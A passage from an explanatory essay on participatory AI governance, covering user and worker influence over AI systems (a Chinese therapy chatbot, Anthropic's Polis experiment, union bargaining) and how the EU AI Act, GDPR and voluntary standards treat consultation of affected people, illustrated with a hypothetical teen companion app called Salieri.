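A narrower power may therefore work better. An independent panel could delay the release until the company had answered every finding above an agreed severity, but it couldn't demand a particular answer. Alternatively, the company could set its own stopping rule in advance, such as not opening Salieri to under-18s until the safeguard works when users delete messages. The rule should name someone to check this whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch date.

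Outside gatekeepers can already keep a product away from customers, which workshop participants can't do. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees tested an app for virtually trying on make-up and clothes. At first its results didn't meet Apple's standards for release on the App Store, which put the company under a lot of pressure. But an app store can enforce only its own standards.

### Cases in which people changed a system

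In one of the clearest cases, a Chinese company building an AI therapy tool changed it because of how users reacted. The company had asked psychologists to guide the tool's training. An engineer told Ren and colleagues that the psychologists' questionnaires were sound in themselves, but users became confused, impatient or anxious when an AI system sent them. The company replaced them with shorter ones. It also arranged for human counsellors to step in when test users showed serious distress.

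This supports the knowledge reason for involving users, because they revealed a problem that experienced psychologists hadn't foreseen. It supports the rights reason less, because the engineer didn't describe users deciding anything, and the company presumably wanted a questionnaire that people would finish. His account is also the only evidence for the change, and it doesn't show that the shorter version measures distress as well as the original.

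Anthropic has used the public's views to change how it trains a model. Deep Ganguli told the National Academies workshop that his team had first written its own principles for how its models should behave. The team then used Polis, an online tool, to let members of the public propose and debate principles, and the company's developers wrote new training rules based on the results. The team thought the resulting model was less biased, though Ganguli acknowledged that outside confirmation would be valuable.

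Workers have had more power where an organisation already represented them. Thomas Kochan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described how Kaiser Permanente, a US healthcare company, involved its staff and their unions in designing new facilities and the technology in them. He also pointed to the strikes by American screenwriters and actors, which won limits on the use of AI. He and another speaker, Veena Dubal, gave examples of university teachers deciding together how their campuses would use new technology, but thought few other workers had that much power.

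A union can return to an issue later and its members can refuse to work, but four people who met for the first time at a Salieri session have neither option. They could stop using the product, but the people with the most reason to complain are those who rely on it every night, and they would find it hardest to stop. None of these cases involved a one-off session before release in which users and practitioners listed harms together, so they don't show how much influence such a session would have. They do suggest that Salieri's makers should find out whether a users' association or youth organisation could follow up on the list after the session.

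### What laws and standards ask for

*Article 27* of the EU's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires some organisations to carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before they first use a high-risk AI system. The current rules cover public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for certain purposes in banking and insurance. The assessment must name the groups the system is likely to affect and the specific harms they may suffer. It must also describe human oversight and what the organisation will do if those harms occur, including how people can complain. The organisation must then send the results to a national authority.

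Article 27 doesn't require anyone to consult the people named in the assessment. A council that used a high-risk system to decide who receives home care would have to describe the risks to disabled residents, but could do so without speaking to any of them. The Act encourages consultation in its recitals, the introductory notes that explain a law but don't bind anyone. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 96* suggests that organisations "could involve relevant stakeholders", including representatives of affected groups, where appropriate.

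Ullstein and colleagues compared the recitals with the binding articles and found the same gap elsewhere. Article 9, on how the makers of high-risk systems must manage risk, doesn't mention participation either. Only Article 95, on voluntary codes of conduct, explicitly suggests it. The researchers also found that participation could help organisations meet some of their duties, such as checking data and testing a system's resilience. A company could therefore count participation towards compliance if it already wants to involve people, but it can also comply without doing so.

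The 2026 amendment came into force on 27 July. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it postponed the duties for systems covered by Article 27 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so organisations don't yet have to carry out these assessments. The amendment also lets them refer to or copy from an assessment they have already made under data protection law, if it covers the same obligation. The Commission's AI Office must produce a questionnaire template that allows this.

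The digital-rights network EDRi welcomed the decision to keep the assessments, which some had pushed to weaken or remove. But it warns in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that copying could become a shortcut that narrows the assessments to data protection. An organisation might carefully describe who can read a disabled resident's file but say little about what happens to her if the system wrongly refuses her care.

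The shortcut could also help, because data protection law goes further on consultation. Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to seek the views of the people whose data it uses, or their representatives, "where appropriate". *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, by Kaminski and Malgieri, describes a wider turn towards participation in data protection and AI law. If a council has properly consulted residents about their data, it could use what they said in the newer assessment. But "where appropriate" gives a reluctant organisation a lot of room to decide that consultation isn't needed.

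For Salieri, the GDPR would probably matter more than Article 27. The company sells to private individuals, who don't count as organisations deploying AI, and Article 27 wouldn't normally cover a companion for personal use. But the company stores intimate conversations, so it would probably need a data protection assessment for its European users. That assessment should cover harm to the sister whose divorce Salieri remembers, but perhaps not harm to a user who stops seeing his friends.

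A law can also protect people who would never be invited to a session. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, explains that the amendment bans AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. The schoolgirls in the Spanish town didn't need to persuade the app's makers in a workshop, because nobody should have been free to sell it for that purpose.

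Outside the EU, rules mostly encourage consultation. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US agency NIST is voluntary, and Ullstein and colleagues describe it as part of a push for engagement that has no legal force. In 2023, the US president ordered federal agencies to engage with affected communities, but the government has since revoked the order. A bill introduced in Congress in June 2025, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, would require companies to "meaningfully consult" relevant people when assessing an algorithm's impact.

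The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a method called HUDERIA for assessing AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Engaging with affected people is one of its main steps, but the method is non-binding guidance. ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard on AI impact assessments, is also voluntary, so it creates no legal duty to consult anyone unless a law or contract refers to it.

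| Rule or standard | Does it bind organisations? | Consulting users or affected people |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Yes, for makers of high-risk systems | Absent |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Yes, from 2 December 2027, for some users of high-risk systems | Absent from the article, encouraged in Recital 96 |
| EU AI Act, Article 95 | No | Encouraged |
| GDPR, Article 35 | Yes | Required where appropriate |
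| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | No | Encouraged |
| HUDERIA | No | Encouraged |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | No | Not required by law |

Kallina and colleagues think that legal pressure could do a lot to change companies' habits, since practitioners already prioritise what the law requires. They propose a compulsory assessment at the start of development, in which a company would report how it had agreed on the system's purpose with the people the system would affect. Article 27, by contrast, applies mostly to the organisation that uses a system, just before first use, when another company may have finished designing it years earlier. Under the proposal, before an engineer had written any of Salieri, its makers would have to explain who had helped them decide to build a companion for teenagers.
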